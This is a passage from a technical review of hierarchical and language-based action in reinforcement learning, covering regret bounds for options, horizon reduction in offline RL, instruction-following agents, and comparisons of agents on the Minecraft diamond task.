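Theorists have also proved direct limits on how much an agent loses while learning to use options. They usually measure this by regret, the total reward that the agent gives up compared with one that behaved optimally from the start. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that plays K episodes with options that someone else has supplied. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term in their upper limit on its regret is

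T × S × d × √(O × K)

where O is the number of options and d is the number of decisions in an episode, roughly T divided by the average length of an option. Putting primitive actions in place of options gives d = T and O = A. In the running example, the instructions cut d from 100 to 5 but raise the square root of the number of choices from 2 to about 4.5, so the limit falls by a factor of nine. Part of this comes from allowing the environment's rules to differ from one step of an episode to the next. If the rules stayed fixed, the same reasoning would give a factor of about two.

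Both figures are tiny compared with the saving in blind search, because these algorithms explore systematically and don't try all 10^60 sequences. The figures also come from comparing upper limits on regret, and actual regret may be lower. If the agent also has to learn how to carry out the options, Drappo and colleagues' guarantee weakens, and the limit on regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of K^(1/2). Learning the hierarchy from scratch is then preferable only up to a certain number of episodes.

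Options can also cause a loss that learning can't reduce, because the best policy may need a sequence of primitive actions that no combination of options produces. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) adds this loss to the regret as a separate term, equal to the number of steps multiplied by the difference in average reward between the best policy overall and the best policy the options allow. If that difference is 0.01 per step, the agent loses 10,000 in reward over a million steps, however well it learns to use its options. The rest of the regret grows only with the square root of time, so any permanent loss eventually outweighs what the options saved. An agent can therefore use a crude set of options for a task it will do only a few times, but may be better off with primitive actions if it will do the task for years.

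Fruit and Lazaric also show that a small change in how options end can remove the benefit of using them. In a square grid, they replaced an agent's four moves with four options, each of which keeps going in one direction for up to m cells. Each option was equally likely to stop after any number of cells up to m, so the agent could still reach neighbouring cells fairly easily. As m increased, regret fell below that of an agent with ordinary moves, then rose above it. In theory, the best m is about the square root of the grid's width.

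In a variant, every option moved exactly m cells. The agent could still collect as much reward as before, but no value of m met Fruit and Lazaric's condition for an improvement. To get to an adjacent cell, the agent might first have to reach the target, which sent it to a random cell. A language agent faces a similar problem if its tools only make large changes, such as a command that rewrites a whole file to fix one character.

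### Learning from a billion recorded steps

In the theory so far, larger actions help mostly by improving exploration. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent only on recorded data, can show whether they also help with learning, because the agent never explores. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training with up to a billion recorded steps per environment, about a thousand times the usual amount.

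The researchers tested four standard methods, one of which only imitated the recordings, on four difficult tasks for simulated robots. In one task, an arm has to move eight cubes into position. In two others, it has to press buttons to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out, and in the last, a humanoid has to walk through a giant maze. No method mastered all four tasks. None succeeded with the eight cubes, and performance on the other tasks often levelled off well below 100% as the amount of data grew. Using a network of 591 million parameters, about 35 times larger than the original, improved performance on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

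Park and colleagues suspected that the methods failed because the tasks were long. The recordings were probably not the cause, since the methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects using data from the same scripts. The researchers tested the effect of task length with an artificial problem called the combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the end. The data covered all the states evenly, so the agent did not need to explore.

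Standard value learning trains the estimate for each state to match the estimate for the next, so an error in one passes back to the state before it. In a lock with 4,096 states, errors can pass back about 4,096 times on the way to the start. A 64-step version of the same algorithm adds up 64 steps of recorded reward before it relies on an estimate, so errors can pass back only about 64 times. Park and colleagues varied the lock from 256 to 4,096 states and found that the one-step version deteriorated faster as the lock got longer. Both versions made similar errors on individual updates, but the one-step version's final values were much less accurate, especially far from the end. Larger networks and different learning rates made little difference.

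This is good evidence that long horizons impair learning as well as exploration. It is weaker evidence for larger actions, because the 64-step agent still chose an action in every state, making as many decisions as the one-step agent, and had to learn every correct answer. Li and colleagues' measure of learning difficulty doesn't capture this effect on learning, because it assumes that the agent can store an exact value for every state, with no errors building up from one estimate to the next.

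On the robot tasks, the same change improved results substantially in many cases, with the network and training objective otherwise unchanged. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that adding up a few steps of reward could provide much of a hierarchy's benefit for learning. But on the task with eight cubes, agents still struggled to succeed at all without a two-level hierarchy. Park and colleagues argue that the right motor command depends on a distant goal in a very complicated way, and that each level of the hierarchy has something simpler to learn.

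Their own method, SHARSA, reduces the horizon in both ways. A higher-level policy proposes several states the robot might reach some steps later, the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value, and a lower-level policy tries to get there. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, although they didn't master all of them, and more data sometimes made the results worse. The subgoals were simulation states, so a hierarchy can help with learning even without language.

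## How was language used to command learned skills before 2020?

Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups trained controllers from scratch to turn instructions into behaviour, and most also trained a second policy to issue the instructions. These systems used small networks in simulated worlds and got hardly any of their knowledge from pretraining, so they are a good test of what language contributes without it.

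### Two policies and a checker

The most complete example is the system Jiang and colleagues built in 2019. A simulated table holds five balls of different colours. The agent can push any ball in one of eight directions, which gives it 40 primitive actions. Its tasks are to arrange the balls, for example in a line with the colours in a set order. It receives a reward of −10 at every step until the whole arrangement is correct, so a nearly correct arrangement earns no more than a random one.

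A high-level policy observes the table and picks one of 80 fixed instructions. A low-level policy then makes five pushes to carry it out, and the high-level policy picks again. Each instruction is a question, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?", and the low-level policy has to arrange the objects so that the answer is yes. The five-push limit replaces the stopping rule that an option would have.

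Two programs inside the simulator supply the feedback. The checker returns 1 if the state of the table satisfies a given instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The language supervisor lists all the instructions a state satisfies. The low-level policy trains first and gets a reward of 1 whenever it satisfies its current instruction. It learns nothing about the layout tasks, so Jiang and colleagues could use the same low-level policy for three of them. The high-level policy then learns each task from that task's own reward.

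### How a failed attempt becomes a lesson

Early in training, the low-level policy rarely follows its instruction, so almost all its rewards are zero. Jiang and colleagues addressed this with hindsight instruction relabelling, which builds on an earlier method called hindsight experience replay. In that method, an agent that misses its target also learns from the attempt as if the state it reached had been the target.

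Suppose the instruction is to get the red ball to the left of the blue one, and the agent makes three pushes:

1. It pushes the cyan ball, but no instruction becomes true.
2. It pushes the cyan ball again, and the ball ends up behind the green one.
3. It pushes the red ball the wrong way, and again no instruction becomes true.

All three pushes earn zero. The algorithm compares the supervisor's lists from before and after each push and finds that the second push made "cyan behind green" true. It stores a copy of that push with "cyan behind green" as the instruction and a reward of 1. It also stores a copy of the first push with the same instruction and a reward of 0.9, because the success came one step later and the discount factor is 0.9. The third push gets no new instruction, since nothing became true during it or afterwards. The agent thus gets two useful examples of how to move the cyan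 ball from a failed attempt to move the red one.

Chan, Wu and colleagues had described a similar method a few months earlier in *ACTRCE* (2019). In their version of the shooter game Doom, an agent told to go to the armour might reach a blue torch instead. A "teacher" program would then relabel the episode as a successful attempt to go to the blue torch.

They also explain why a sentence makes a better label than a state. An agent can approach the torch from many directions, and each gives a different screen image. A goal image matches only one of these, while "go to the blue torch" covers them all. A sentence can describe many states at once and leave out details that don't matter, which a planner also needs from a subgoal.

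### The argument from compositionality

Five balls of different colours and four directions give 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 statements such as "the cyan ball is behind the green ball". A learner that treats these as unrelated has 80 skills to practise, while one that understands the colours, directions and word order can follow all 80, perhaps after practising only some of them. Adding a ball of a sixth colour would add one word to learn but 40 new statements.

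Because language is compositional, the argument goes, the number of skills it can describe grows much faster than the work of learning them. If so, having many skills to choose from need not slow learning as much as Li and colleagues' measure suggests.

Jiang and colleagues trained the low-level policy on 600 instructions, which paraphrases expanded to more than 10,000, and then replaced the sentences with other codes. With an arbitrary code for each instruction, the policy did as well as with language, or better, when there were few codes. It got worse as the number grew, while the policy given sentences improved. A policy given an instruction's words without their order couldn't distinguish "red behind green" from "green behind red". It learned faster at first, then levelled off at about eight completed instructions per episode of 100 pushes.

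The most informative comparison used a network that compressed each sentence into a list of numbers. The sentence could be recovered perfectly from these numbers, so the policy got the same information and rewards, but without separate words. The table shows the average number of instructions completed per episode, for training instructions and for new ones.

| Instructions | Sentences | Compressed code | Random pushes |
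|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, training | 21.5 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Random split, new | 21.5 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| "Red" split, training | 20.1 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| "Red" split, new | 8.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the "red" split, no training instruction had the word "red" in its first half, and every new instruction did. The policy that read sentences completed about ten times as many of the new instructions as the policy that used the compressed code. But the sentence-reading policy still lost 60% of its performance, so it had only partly learned that "red" can appear anywhere in an instruction. The policy with the compressed code also did badly on the training instructions, so some of the difference comes from the code being hard to learn.

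The result for arbitrary codes is also weaker evidence than it looks. A designer could leave out the extra codes for the same instruction, since they give the agent nothing new to do. For a few dozen skills, a numbered list would probably have worked as well as language.

### Eighty buttons

Jiang and colleagues tested the whole system on three tasks: satisfying ten constraints on the balls' positions, ordering the balls by colour, and arranging four balls around a fifth. It solved all three. A standard algorithm without a hierarchy solved two, and learned more slowly even when the researchers added the low-level policy's training steps to the language system's total. When the agents had to work from images, the standard algorithm made no progress on any task. The language system solved them all, though its low-level policy first needed about five million training steps.

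Two other hierarchical methods, option-critic (with 8, 16 or 32 options) and HIRO, failed to learn a reasonable policy. HIRO's higher level sets target positions instead of sentences. Neither method had the checker, the supervisor or a list of instructions suited to the tasks. Option-critic had to discover its skills from a reward it almost never received, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call its failure unsurprising. The comparison is good evidence that well-chosen subgoals with frequent feedback help, but it does little to show whether those subgoals have to be sentences.

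The high-level policy made no use of language. It chose each instruction independently, so 80 arbitrary labels would have worked just as well. The instructions also saved only a modest number of decisions, since each covered five pushes. By Li and colleagues' measure, replacing a choice of 40 pushes with a choice of 80 five-push instructions makes learning at most 40 × 5 / 80 = 2.5 times easier.

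The benefit for exploration was probably much larger, because there are about 100 million possible sequences of five pushes. Jiang and colleagues found that choosing random instructions earned far more reward than choosing random pushes, which almost never reached a goal. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that hierarchy helps mainly with exploration.

An appendix describes an attempt to replace the fixed list with a small language model. The model had a vocabulary of 50 words and was trained on 10,000 sample instructions to turn ten numbers into a sentence. The high-level policy chose the numbers. On a task with objects of several shapes, this approach did about as well as a policy with a fixed list, though that policy was a weaker version than the one in the main experiments. The model also tended to leave out some kinds of sentence. It learned what instructions look like from a random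 sample, which contained no information about which instruction would be useful next.

### Reusing named skills

Klissarov and colleagues compare reusable skills to functions in a program, which a programmer can combine without knowing how each one works. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) describes an early system of this kind. For each task, a person writes a "sketch", or list of named steps, such as "get wood, use toolshed" for making a plank and "get wood, use workbench" for making a stick. The agent has a separate network for each name and runs the networks in order, and each network controls when the next one takes over. Nobody tells the agent what the names mean, and in a crafting game it earns a reward only for finishing the whole task. But both tasks use the "get wood" network, so it has to learn something useful for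 both.

In this game, a two-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft, the agent completed 89% of its tasks. A single network that received the whole sketch as input completed 49%, and option-critic completed 47%. Andreas and colleagues then tested two four-step tasks that they had left out of training. The agent completed 77% of attempts when it had the new sketches, and 76% when it had to find a suitable order of steps by trial and error. The single network completed 1% with the sketches. This is strong evidence that reusing parts helps, but not that language does, because the names could have been arbitrary symbols. Jiang and colleagues later trained an agent on the same game with less experience, but they rewarded it for each completed step.

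Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, trained a hierarchy of policies in stages. Their agent operated in two rooms in Minecraft and learned 24 two-word instructions, which combined the verbs "find", "get", "put" and "stack" with six block colours. At each stage, a new policy could either take a primitive action or give an instruction to the policy from the stage before. For example, a policy learning to get a blue block could instruct the earlier policy to find one. The system also recorded which instruction tended to follow which in the agent's successful episodes, and used these frequencies as a small prior over plans to guide later choices.

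Shu and colleagues trained the agent to get a block when it was the only one in the room, then added other blocks as distractions. The agent still got the right block 94% of the time, compared with 29% for a single policy without a hierarchy. The single policy also failed to learn the full set of tasks, including stacking, in four days of training. However, a person had to decide which skills the agent would learn at each stage.

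### An agent that writes itself orders

*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) gave language a larger role, in a strategy game designed for the purpose. People played in pairs, one writing instructions and the other controlling the army. The 5,392 games produced about 76,000 instructions, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine", each corresponding to roughly seven low-level actions. The resulting agent followed instructions it wrote itself, using one network trained to imitate the instructors and another trained to imitate the players who carried out the instructions.

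This agent won 57.9% of its games against a model that imitated the low-level actions directly, and lost 30.5%. The win rate fell to 49.6% when the network that carried out the instructions treated each one as an unrelated code. The direct-imitation model won 41.2% of its games against a copy of itself, so about half of the agent's improvement came from having instructions at all, and the rest from using their wording.

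Hu and colleagues also varied how many instructions the agent could choose from, which bears on the argument from compositionality. An instructor network that read the instructions as sequences of words won 47.8% of its games with 50 instructions to choose from and 57.9% with 500. An instructor that treated the instructions as unrelated codes won 44.6% with 50 and 43.1% with 500. The larger set therefore helped only the instructor that could use similarities between instructions. These networks learned by imitation, so the result doesn't show that a large set is harmless for an agent that has to explore.

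The agent sometimes ordered an attack with units it didn't have, which an initiation set would have ruled out. The other network also sometimes acted without an instruction, so the written plan wasn't always a complete record of what the agent did.

### Do the words keep their meaning?

When a plan is written in sentences, a person can quickly see if a step is wrong. In Shu and colleagues' system, for example, the plan for "Stack blue" is "Get blue", "Find blue", "Put blue". But this only works if the words in the controller's instructions keep their ordinary meanings, and training can change what they mean.

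In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), Jacob, Lewis and Andreas continued training Hu and colleagues' two networks together, rewarding them only for winning. The win rate against scripted opponents rose from 30% to 66%, but the instructions started to lose their meaning. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen in this game, so the reward encourages an agent to make a spearman when it is told to make a swordman.

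They prove this can happen even in a game with two messages, "push red" and "push blue". Suppose the executor obeys each message 70% of the time, but the instructor sends the right one only 20% of the time. The executor does better by learning to do the opposite of what it hears, and the pair ends up cooperating perfectly with the meanings swapped. In this simple model, the swap happens whenever the two probabilities add to less than 1.

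An instructor and an executor are less able to maintain a private code when the executor also serves instructors with different tasks. In the strategy game, when training covered three sets of rules, the mismatch between the units ordered and the units produced fell by about a third, and the win rate rose to 77%. Some drift remained, so instructions can be readable but inaccurate when training rewards only success.

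### Who knew what to do next?

None of these agents could work out a sensible plan from general knowledge. Andreas and colleagues' sketch for getting a gem is to get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the toolshed and use the axe. The crafting game has eight named steps, so there are 8^5 = 32,768 possible five-step plans. Someone who knows roughly how tools are made can see that most of them are pointless, but the agent had no basis for preferring one to another until a person instructed it or it learned from rewards. Hu and colleagues' agent learned the most about which instruction should come next, and it needed thousands of recorded games to do so.

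The skills were just as narrow. When Shu and colleagues removed the wall between their two rooms, the agent got the right block 65% of the time, down from 97%. Jiang and colleagues' low-level policy learned only to push objects around one simulated table, yet training it on one graphics processor took about two days from exact positions and six days from images, at least as long as training the high-level policy.

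Chan and colleagues came closest to using outside knowledge. They gave some of their agents a sentence encoder pretrained on ordinary text, which let them follow instructions containing words they had never seen during training in Doom. The encoder helped agents understand instructions but not choose them. Later systems used pretrained language models to choose the instructions, often still relying on learned controllers to carry them out.

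## Was it language or pretraining that solved the Minecraft diamond task?

Researchers have tried many kinds of agents on the Minecraft diamond task, from networks that start by pressing keys at random to language models that write programs. Comparing their results helps separate the effect of larger actions from the effect of pretraining. Agents using a keyboard and mouse have also found diamonds, so the task doesn't require acting in language. Pretraining makes a very large difference when the controls stay the same, although hand-designed actions and rewards can partly replace it.

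### Twelve items and 24,000 actions

Minecraft players gather materials from a world made of one-metre blocks and turn them into tools. In the diamond task, each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and the agent starts with nothing. It has to work through a chain of twelve items:

1. It chops a tree for logs, and turns the logs into planks and sticks.
2. It makes a crafting table, and uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe.
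3. It mines cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe, and makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace.
4. It mines iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelts the ore into ingots, and makes an iron pickaxe.
5. It digs with the iron pickaxe until it finds a diamond.

The agent chooses an action 20 times a second. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports how many actions proficient players need. The median was 970 for a crafting table, 1,390 for wooden tools and 2,790 for stone tools. A diamond pickaxe usually took more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Even getting one log from a tree straight ahead takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacked at random half the time would do that about once in 10^18 tries.

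The task is much shorter as a list of instructions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) guides its agent to a diamond with 25 subgoals, such as mining ten logs or making a furnace. Each subgoal takes nearly a thousand primitive actions on average, so the argument's first premise, that each language-level action covers many primitive ones, holds here.

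### Contests with and without hand-designed actions

Between 2019 and 2021, the MineRL contests challenged teams to find a diamond within 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play. In *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report that agents earned 1 point for the first log, generally more for later items and 1,024 for the diamond, for a maximum of 1,571. In the main contest, agents could learn from recordings of people playing, but could take only eight million steps in the game themselves, enough for about 450 full episodes.

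The team that came third in 2019 described its method in Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*. Its agent learned to imitate the recordings, then improved through reinforcement learning. The best version averaged 48 points, against 1,004 for the human players. No episode scored more than 163, the total for every item up to iron ore.

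Plain reinforcement learning cut the imitation-trained agent's average score from over 10 to about 3. The agent reached the early items far more often than the later ones, so most of its updates concerned the early items and overwrote what it had learned about the rest. In a long chain of tasks, an agent can lose a skill this way before it gets far enough to use it. Scheller and colleagues had to add several safeguards against this forgetting.

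In the 2021 main track, the meaning of the controls was disguised and hand-designed behaviour was banned. The winner, a hierarchical agent that switched between learned skills, averaged 77 points. Another team trained GPT-2, a language model pretrained on web text, to imitate players. The model learned faster and scored higher than a similar network trained from scratch, even though its inputs and actions contained no readable words. So language pretraining can help an agent that doesn't act in language, but no agent in this track found a diamond.

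Agents found diamonds for the first time in the contests on an easier track, where teams could do almost anything. The winning team designed 20 actions by hand, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and wrote a more elaborate reward. It then trained its agent with reinforcement learning over 2.5 billion frames of play, and the agent found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The runner-up relied mostly on a hand-written program, used a learned policy only for chopping trees, and found a diamond in 10% of its runs. One of its actions was to attack until the inventory changed or time ran out, so that action had the explicit stopping rule that an option needs.

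Kanervisto and colleagues point out that different parts of the task suit different methods. Crafting a wooden pickaxe is easy to program but hard to learn, because an agent needs to do it only once per episode. Finding a tree and walking to it is hard to program, so teams did better when their agents learned it. A few well-chosen actions can therefore remove the parts of the task that reinforcement learning handles worst, without any language.

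### One keyboard, two starting points

VPT provides the clearest test of pretraining, because it changes the agent's starting point but not its controls. The agent sees the screen and uses the same keyboard and mouse controls as a human player, including dragging items around the crafting menu. Baker and colleagues trained it in four stages:

1. They recorded about 2,000 hours of people playing, with every key press and mouse movement, and trained a network to infer the actions from the video. This is easier than choosing actions, because the network can look at what happened afterwards.
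2. They used that network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and trained a second network to imitate the labelled play.
3. They trained the imitator further on videos of the early part of the game.
4. They improved it by reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit managed 57%, 15% and 12%. An agent trained with the same reinforcement learning but from a random starting policy earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

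This is strong evidence for the third premise, which concerns the prior. With pretraining, reinforcement learning could sometimes finish a task that it could otherwise barely begin. The actions were no larger and the episode had the same number of steps, so the difference can't come from a shorter horizon.

Reinforcement learning depended on the prior. When Baker and colleagues skipped the third stage, the agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but never to smelt the ore. They suspect that the pretrained network gave smelting too little probability for the agent to discover it. When they instead removed a penalty that kept the agent close to its pretrained behaviour, it obtained only the earliest items, probably because it forgot the later skills while practising the first ones, much as the 2019 contest agent had.

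VPT's prior came from videos of Minecraft itself, and the agent couldn't take written instructions in these experiments. Pretraining also took a lot of compute, with the main run lasting about nine days on 720 graphics processors. VPT shows that an agent can solve the task without a shorter list of decisions, but it leaves open whether knowledge from ordinary text would have been enough.

### Diamonds from scratch

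DreamerV3, which learns without human data, found diamonds a year later. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and practises inside the model's predictions as well as collecting experience in the game. In Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, all ten agents trained on the task found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Three other algorithms got no further than an iron pickaxe. However, DreamerV3 couldn't get diamonds reliably, and at the end of training it found one in only 0.4% of episodes.

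DreamerV3's controls were also simpler than VPT's. It could craft an item with one action instead of navigating a menu. The jump key stayed pressed for 200 milliseconds at a time, and Hafner and colleagues adopted a block-breaking setting from earlier work because an agent that samples its actions at random has trouble holding a key down. DreamerV3 also received its inventory as numbers. With these changes, people built a little temporal abstraction into the game where random key presses are least likely to succeed.

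The rewards helped as well. DreamerV3 received one point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items in an episode. Its discount factor was 0.997, which makes it look ahead about 333 steps, or 17 seconds. With this discount, a reward 24,000 steps away keeps only about 5 × 10^-32 of its value. But the agent earned a point for the log, then the planks, then the sticks, so it didn't have to connect its first log directly to a diamond. The rewards in effect gave it a plan, which it still had to learn to carry out.

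### Subgoals and pretraining in the same experiment

Dreamer 4 (2025) returned to an ordinary keyboard and mouse and had to craft through the game's menus. It learned only from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the real game. It first learned to predict the recordings, then to imitate them, and finally improved through reinforcement learning inside its own world model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. When it succeeded, it took an average of 20.7 minutes, or about 24,800 actions, to reach a diamond.

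Although 0.7% is a low rate, the tests leading up to it are unusually informative. Hafner and colleagues compared agents that only imitated the recordings, varying whether they were pretrained as a world model and whether they were given the list of 25 subgoals. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent made two important tools.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe, no subgoals | Stone pickaxe, with subgoals | Iron pickaxe, no subgoals | Iron pickaxe, with subgoals |
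|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 8.8% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Pretrained as a world model | 38.4% | 89.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

For the stone pickaxe, either kind of help made a large difference. For the iron pickaxe, the agent scored near zero with only one of them and 16.9% with both. That makes sense for a long chain of steps, where an agent has to know which step comes next and be able to complete each one. An experiment that changes only one kind of help can make it look unimportant.

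The subgoals were arbitrary codes, though Hafner and colleagues say that text would have worked easily too. A person had written the order of the subgoals in advance, and the agent still chose every key press and mouse movement. The benefit of the subgoals is therefore evidence that a plan helps, but not that larger actions help, because an agent can follow a plan without making any fewer decisions at the keyboard.

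The same experiments included an agent that started from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images. It made an iron pickaxe in 11.2% of episodes, far more than the 0.6% for the agent trained from scratch. The agent that had learned to predict Minecraft video did better, at 16.9%, even though Gemma 3 was pretrained with much more data and computation. This fits Yao's concession that language pretraining gives a weaker prior for games than for conversation, at least when the agent has to act through a keyboard. None of these agents, which learned by imitation, found a diamond. Only the full Dreamer 4 did, after reinforcement learning, which also raised its iron pickaxe rate to 29%.

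### Programs instead of key presses

Voyager takes the opposite approach. In Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), *VOYAGER*, the language model GPT-4 writes short programs that call Mineflayer, a software library for controlling a Minecraft character. No one trained the model's weights on the task. The agent works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current situation, such as mining some iron.
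2. It writes a program for the task, with up to five relevant programs from earlier successes as examples.
3. The program runs, and GPT-4 receives any error messages and a description of the result.
4. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the model revises the program, for up to four rounds in all.
5. A successful program goes into a library for later use.

Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 rounds of prompting. Without its skill library, it made none in three runs. In a later test, it kept the library but started in a new world, where it had to make a diamond pickaxe. It succeeded in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds, compared with two of three without the library. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but even 102 rounds is far fewer than 24,000 key presses.

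However, a round contains more than one choice, because GPT-4 has to decide what a whole program should do and a second call has to judge the result. The programs can also include a stopping rule, which a plain sentence like "look for iron" leaves out. For example, one command makes the character explore in a chosen direction until a condition that GPT-4 writes is true.

Large actions and a pretrained model weren't sufficient. Wang and colleagues adapted two simpler ways of prompting language models, ReAct and Reflexion, to the same environment. Neither made even a wooden tool in three runs, although the goal of discovering as many things as possible may not have suited them. Replacing Voyager's proposed tasks with random ones cut the number of different items it found by 93%. With GPT-4 writing the code, it found 5.7 times as many different items as with the weaker GPT-3.5. Neither test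 changed the game commands, so knowing what to attempt and how to program it also mattered.

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the role of knowledge easier to measure. Its language model breaks a goal into subgoals, then plans each one with nine kinds of action, such as exploring, approaching an object, mining and crafting. Hand-written scripts turn these actions into key presses and mouse movements. The full agent found a diamond within 12,000 steps in 67.5% of 40 games.

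The researchers began with just the language model and the scripted actions, then added the other parts one at a time:

| Agent | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and scripted actions | 0% | 0% |
| Adding subgoals | 2.5% | 0% |
| Adding feedback on each action | 20% | 5% |
| Adding recipes and text from a Minecraft wiki | 57.5% | 35% |
| Adding a memory of successful plans | 95% | 67.5% |

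The actions were the same throughout, so their size can't explain the rise from 0% to 67.5%. The wiki text increased the diamond rate sevenfold, partly by giving the depth at which diamonds are common, which an agent with no prior knowledge would need many episodes to discover. But this knowledge was useful because scripts could dig to the right depth and collect the diamonds. The experiment doesn't show how well the same model and wiki would do with only a keyboard.

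Zhu and colleagues also report that their agent needed no GPUs for training, whereas VPT needed 6,480 GPU-days. This comparison leaves out the compute someone else had already used to pretrain the language model, and the work of writing the scripts. It is fair for a team that wants a diamond and already has access to such a model, but it is a poor measure of the total amount of learning behind each agent.

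### What else changed along with the actions?

Besides larger actions, the successful language agents had scripts that could play parts of the game well and information that other agents had to work out from the screen. The table compares the systems that found diamonds.

| System | Crafting | Breaking blocks | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Through the game's menus | Agent holds the attack button | Screen image |
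| DreamerV3 | One action per item | Simplified setting | Small screen image, inventory and health |
| Dreamer 4 | Through the game's menus | Agent holds the attack button | Screen image |
| Voyager | One command per item | One command for a number of blocks | Text with inventory, position and nearby blocks |
| *Ghost in the Minecraft* | One scripted action | One scripted action | Text feedback, while scripts use distance readings and a map of nearby blocks |

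Voyager received a text list of the kinds of block within 32 blocks of its character, and it could find and mine a chosen kind within that distance with a single command. Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that work from the screen, because they weren't trying to solve perception or motor control. They were right, and the same caution applies to comparing the diamond rates of *Ghost in the Minecraft* (67.5%) and VPT (almost 20%). Both agents had ten minutes, but they differed in their controls, their information and their knowledge of the game. Part of the difference may also come from the quality of the scripts. Zhu and colleagues list a diamond rate of only 0.6% for DEPS, an earlier agent whose language-model planner relied on learned skills rather than scripts.

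Hidden information alone can greatly affect how often an agent finds diamonds. *EviCraft* (2026) tested the same models in two conditions. In one, an agent could use only what its character could perceive. In the other, it could use the state of the surrounding world as loaded by the game. The smaller "Flash" models found diamonds in 76% to 94% of runs with the loaded state, but in only 32% to 40% with perception alone. In the perception condition, 82% to 92% of their runs still reached an iron pickaxe, so the unsuccessful runs had usually completed the whole chain of tools but failed to find a diamond hidden in rock.

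Doubling the time limit to 144,000 game ticks, or two hours, raised DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's success rate only from 32% to 46%. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of runs using only what it could perceive. So a good language agent doesn't need to see through rock, but earlier success rates from scripted interfaces probably overstate how much of the task the agents solved by planning.

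Agents that write code have now gone beyond mining diamonds and completed the whole game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), several agents worked together through Mineflayer, and their fight in the game's final region, the End, lasted nearly 14 hours. The players died 605 times, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. The agents did this in a single run on the Easy setting, and Mineflayer again revealed blocks behind solid rock. The model also knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. Playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder, according to the paper.

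### Four combinations of actions and knowledge

The results fit into a two-by-two table if pretraining means learning from a large body of text or recorded play before attempting the task. The percentages are the share of episodes in which the agent obtained a diamond, but the time limits range from 10 minutes to an hour.

| | No pretraining | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard-style actions | VPT's controls with a random start: almost no reward. DreamerV3: 0.4%, with simplified controls | VPT: almost 20%. Dreamer 4: 0.7%, without practice in the game |
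| Larger actions | Winner of the easier 2021 contest track: 21%, with 20 hand-designed actions | Voyager: a diamond tool in one run of three. *Ghost in the Minecraft*: 67.5% |

VPT gives a controlled comparison in the top row of the table. Without pretraining, the agent earned almost no reward, and with it, the agent obtained a diamond in nearly a fifth of episodes. The right-hand column has no such comparison for language. Language reduced the number of decisions from about 24,000 keyboard actions to roughly a hundred rounds of prompting, but the table can't show how much of the language agents' success came from that reduction.

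There is little evidence about agents that use larger actions without pretraining. It comes mainly from one strong contest entry, which used no language and relied on actions that people designed for this task. The runner-up was mostly a hand-written program, so it is weak evidence about learning. A better test would give Voyager's commands, or the scripts from *Ghost in the Minecraft*, to an agent that starts by choosing among them at random.

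Such an agent might do quite well. Dreamer 4's 25 subgoals come from a menu of 20, which allows about 3 × 10^32 possible lists of that length. Blind search for the whole list would be hopeless if the only reward were for the diamond. But with the usual reward for each new item, the longest stretch between rewards is five subgoals, which can be filled in only 3.2 million ways. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the quantities of materials and assumes that a script carries out every subgoal reliably. Still, it suggests that reliable skills and frequent rewards could explain much of the success that people attribute to a language model's knowledge.

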